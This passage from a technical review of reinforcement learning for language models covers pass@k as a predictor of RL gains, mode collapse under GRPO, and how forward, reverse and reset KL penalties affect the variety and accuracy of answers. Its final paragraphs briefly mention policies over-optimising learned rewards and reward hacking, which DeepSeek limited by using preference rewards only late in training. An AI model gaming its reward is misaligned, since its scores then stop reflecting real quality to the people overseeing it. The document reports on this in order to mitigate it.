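Held-out loss was a poor guide to answer quality for InstructGPT and LIMA, but Kang and colleagues found it much more useful for predicting the result of RL. As they trained for more passes over the same data, the supervised model's accuracy kept improving, but its held-out loss eventually rose. Models with higher loss gained less from RL.

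Their other predictor is pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 answers is correct. They estimated it from 256 answers per problem. If c of n answers are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) counts the ways to choose k answers from n. A model that gets only 4 of 256 answers right has a pass@64 of about 69% on that problem.

Two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in pass@64. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem half of the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but pass@64 is 50% for the first and nearly 100% for the second. GRPO gets no learning signal from the first model's groups of answers, because the answers in each group are either all right or all wrong. Almost every group from the second model contains both right and wrong answers, so GRPO can learn from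 it.

The table gives R², the share of the variation in final accuracy that each measure predicted. To calculate it, the researchers fitted a line to half of the supervised models and tested it on the other half. The 43% figure came from a different calculation.

| What varied in SFT, and model | Supervised accuracy | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount and repetition, Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
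| Amount and repetition, Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Choice of examples, Llama 3 8B | 0.58 | Not applicable | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples, Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.73 | Not applicable | 0.98 |

Held-out loss does not work for comparing datasets, since a model may have a high loss only because the held-out examples are unlike its training data. Pass@64 avoids this but requires generating at least 64 answers per problem, which takes a lot of compute when answers are long.

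Each row is based on only 10 to 17 supervised models. The standard errors in the second row are between 0.26 and 0.38, so the ranking of the predictors in that row is uncertain. The evidence also covers only mathematics and GRPO, and the table omits Qwen3 because its final scores varied too little to predict.

### Why RL narrows the range of correct answers

Pass@k matters to RL because training turns occasional successes into reliable ones. In the process, it often makes the policy repeat one correct answer and stop producing the others, even though all of them earn the same reward.

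A small calculation shows how. Suppose a policy has a separate logit for each of three answers. It gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and a wrong one 0.6. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and no KL penalty, the average update to the logit of answer i is proportional to

p_i (r_i − r̄)

where r̄ is the policy's average reward, here 0.4. The updates are 0.18, 0.06 and −0.24. The more common correct answer gains three times as much because the policy samples it three times as often. If training continues in small steps, the ratio between the two correct answers grows from 3 to 1 at the start to about 8 to 1 when accuracy reaches 90%, and about 24 to 1 at 99%.

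*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to this objective and says that the KL penalty counteracts it but needs careful tuning. The optimal policy under the penalty keeps equally rewarded answers in the same ratio as the reference policy, so the example would return to 3 to 1. The paper instead proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that answers sampled more often get no extra reinforcement. Developers can then use the KL penalty solely to keep the policy near the reference.

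*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem with a one-layer transformer that writes routes through a network of 100 points. In the supervised stage, the model learned from 10 random routes for each pair of points in the training set. The researchers prove that when valid routes earn a reward of 1, invalid routes earn 0 and there is no KL penalty, each RL update equals an SFT update on the valid routes the model has just written. RL has an advantage over further SFT because it keeps producing new demonstrations. In their experiment, more passes over the original routes lowered accuracy on new pairs, while RL raised it.

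They also prove that once the policy has ruled out invalid steps, its expected distance from a uniform distribution over the valid ones never shrinks. In the experiment, the policy eventually wrote only one route per pair, even across 100 attempts, and its accuracy on new pairs fell as the variety disappeared. The theorem applies to the plain policy gradient. GRPO stops updating on a prompt when every answer in the group is correct, so the narrowing must happen while some answers are still wrong, as in the calculation above.

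With a KL penalty, the planning model kept many routes but could no longer reach full accuracy on its training pairs. The theory gives the reason. At a stable point, the probability of a next step is either zero or proportional to

π_ref(step) exp( v / β )

where v is the chance that the step belongs to a valid route. The penalty thus protects a valid step that the supervised model often takes, and holds back one that it rarely takes. Wang and colleagues suggest that this explains why some studies find that the penalty helps and others that it hurts. It helps when the reference is already capable.

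### A penalty that helps on one task and hurts on another

An experiment from October 2026 supports that explanation. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built five sets of problems with several correct solutions each. A program checks an answer and also identifies which solution it is, so a change of wording does not count as variety. If q_c is the share of correct answers that use solution c, the chance that two correct answers differ is

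1 − Σ q_c²

The measure of variety is 0 for a policy that always uses the same solution and 0.5 for one that divides its correct answers evenly between two solutions. Unlike a count of distinct solutions, it does not rise just because a policy is right more often. Under three RL algorithms on five tasks, variety fell in 14 of 15 comparisons with Qwen 2.5 3B.

The researchers then trained Qwen 2.5 0.5B with KL coefficients from 0.001 to 0.3, using the initial model as the reference. They compared the penalty with replay, which saves one correct answer for each distinct solution the policy finds and keeps training on all of them equally. The replay loss is the negative log-probability per token, so replay amounts to supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations the policy found itself.

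In PantryPlan the model chooses ingredients that meet nutritional limits. In MathIR it solves algebra problems, and different sequences of steps count as different solutions.

| Task and method | Chance that two correct answers differ | At least one of 8 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan, KL coefficient 0.3 | 93.1% | 82.5% |
| PantryPlan, replay | 55.7% | 79.7% |
| MathIR, KL coefficient 0.3 | 9.9% | 20.7% |
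| MathIR, replay | 3.9% | 81.6% |

On PantryPlan, the strong penalty produced more varied and slightly more accurate answers than replay. The initial model's correct answers already differed 91% of the time, so it was a good model to stay close to. On MathIR, the same coefficient preserved a little more variety than replay but left the policy unable to solve most problems.

Compared with ordinary RL, the penalty also raised correctness on PantryPlan and lowered it on MathIR. In separate runs without a penalty, the policy solved 53% of PantryPlan problems and 46% of MathIR problems within eight attempts. Those figures average only two runs per task, but the penalty appears to have prevented a loss of ability on PantryPlan and blocked learning on MathIR.

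On a graph-colouring task, no KL coefficient matched replay's combination of variety and correctness. Supervised training matters to both methods. The KL penalty preserves the reference's spread of answers, including its mistakes, while replay can preserve a solution only if the supervised model makes it likely enough for the policy to find at least once.

The experiment used a very small model and checkable tasks, some with answers only a few characters long. Larger models can also produce narrow output. d'Aliberti and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol harder graph-colouring problems with many valid colourings. Every answer was valid, but eight attempts at a problem produced only 1.16 different colourings on average.

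### Forward and reverse penalties in experiments

Forward KL penalises dropped answers, so it might preserve variety better than the usual reverse KL. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Choice of Divergence* by training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to write SQL queries.

They first sampled eight answers to each prompt from the starting model. They put the prompts it answered correctly at least six times into an easier group and the rest into a harder one. They ran RL with no penalty on the harder group. On the easier group, they dropped the reward and used only a forward-KL or Jensen–Shannon term, calculated on saved correct answers. The forward-KL term therefore amounts to SFT on those answers and needs no reference model in memory during training.

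In the table, Bird is the SQL benchmark that matches the training data, and Spider is a different SQL benchmark. The last column shows the average result on six math benchmarks, with 8 to 64 attempts per problem.

| Method | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Math, several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
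| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL on easier prompts | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon on easier prompts | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

On Bird, forward and reverse KL did about equally well, and every trained model had a lower pass@16 than the model before RL. The differences were larger outside the training task. On mathematics, the model with the reverse-KL penalty lost 12 points, more than the model with no penalty, while the model with the forward-KL penalty lost none.

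However, the experiment changed more than the direction of the penalty. The forward term applied only to prompts the model could already solve and used answers known to be correct, and this selection may explain part of the benefit. When Li and colleagues applied the Jensen–Shannon term and the RL loss to all training prompts, the model kept more variety but improved less. Its pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6%, but its single-answer accuracy fell to 57.4%, below GRPO with no penalty.

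Other tests of KL direction have given mixed results. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* found that reverse KL worked better for mathematics with Qwen3 1.7B Base, probably because forward KL kept the policy's answers more random than was useful. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found a clear advantage for forward KL, but its penalty compares the policy with a modified version of the current policy that protects rare but plausible tokens, not with the supervised model. Forward KL discourages the policy from discarding those tokens without forcing it to copy a rough reference exactly. The better direction therefore seems to depend on whether the reference is worth copying closely, worth covering, or neither.

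Neither direction removes the pressure towards one solution. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, saw accuracy collapse late in long GRPO runs, with or without a KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty. They prove that under either penalty the optimal policy puts almost all of its probability on one strategy if that strategy's reward advantage is large enough relative to the penalty coefficient β. For example, if two strategies are equally likely under the reference policy, a reward gap of 5β under reverse KL gives the better one a 99.3% share. The theorem doesn't apply to strategies with equal rewards.

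Their own training method gives the policy hints for four approaches to each problem and penalises training that strengthens one approach faster than the others. On the 2026 AIME competition, Qwen3 4B scored 56.7% with this method, compared with 43.3% for GRPO with or without a KL penalty. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gap is about four problems. Adding only the hints to GRPO did not help.

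Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, also argue that a penalty towards the reference does not address the main cause. Their method, DMPO, trains the policy to spread its probability within each group of sampled answers according to their rewards. Two answers with equal rewards then have equal targets, even if the supervised model gave one a higher probability. On a set of hard optimisation problems, DMPO scored 43.9% on a measure of solution quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO.

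### Why some recipes drop the penalty

RLVR mostly removes one reason for the penalty, which is to keep answers close to the reward model's training data. A program that compares a final number with the known solution is just as accurate when the reasoning before that number looks unfamiliar, although a flawed checker can still reward bad answers. Dropping the penalty also avoids running a frozen reference model on every sampled answer.

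Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open project from 2025, trained base models using PPO and rule-based rewards, with no supervised stage or KL penalty, and found this was enough for scores and answer lengths to keep growing. DAPO, a modified version of GRPO from the same year, removed the penalty because a model learning to write long reasoning has to move far from its starting point. Both projects started from base models, which had no supervised behaviour to protect.

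Some developers drop the KL penalty even after other post-training. Mistral reports that when it trained its Magistral reasoning models, GRPO policies drifted substantially despite the penalty, so keeping a reference model was not worth the resources. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3's reasoning models with SFT and DPO before RL, and used a judge model for some of the chat rewards. They still left out the penalty and report that this caused neither over-optimisation nor instability. Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with and without the penalty, and their results mostly support leaving it out.

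### Keeping, weakening or resetting it

ProRL, a 2025 paper from Nvidia, argues that the case for dropping the KL penalty came mainly from experiments on base models. The Nvidia team started from a small model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers, and kept the penalty to stabilise a run of more than 2,000 steps. As the policy drifted, the penalty began to dominate the loss and progress slowed, so the team periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy.

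DeepSeek used a similar arrangement for R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained without a supervised stage. It set the KL coefficient to only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. If each of ten such periods ran to its optimum, the result would match that of one period with a coefficient of 0.0001. Resets therefore let the policy drift further from the original model, while the penalty still discourages sudden changes within each period.

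*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) replaces the reference gradually. Its reference is an exponential moving average of the policy, so each update mixes in a small part of the current weights. If each update keeps 99% of the old reference, the original weights' contribution falls by half after about 69 updates. Such a reference restrains rapid change but soon stops preserving the supervised model's balance of answers.

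The best strength for the KL penalty can also differ between tasks within one model. The DeepSeek-V3.2 report recommends tuning the penalty by domain and finds that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. This is consistent with the results on PantryPlan and MathIR, where the same coefficient had opposite effects. Using a single coefficient for every prompt means assuming that the reference model is equally good at all of them.

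Learned rewards call for more caution because a policy can over-optimise them. DeepSeek limited this risk in R1 by using its preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps of the final RL stage, after finding that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. Other safeguards include a fixed KL penalty and the regret-based method of Wang and colleagues, who leave the penalty out of the policy's objective. They instead measure KL during training and use it to decide how large an error in the reward model the policy should be robust to.
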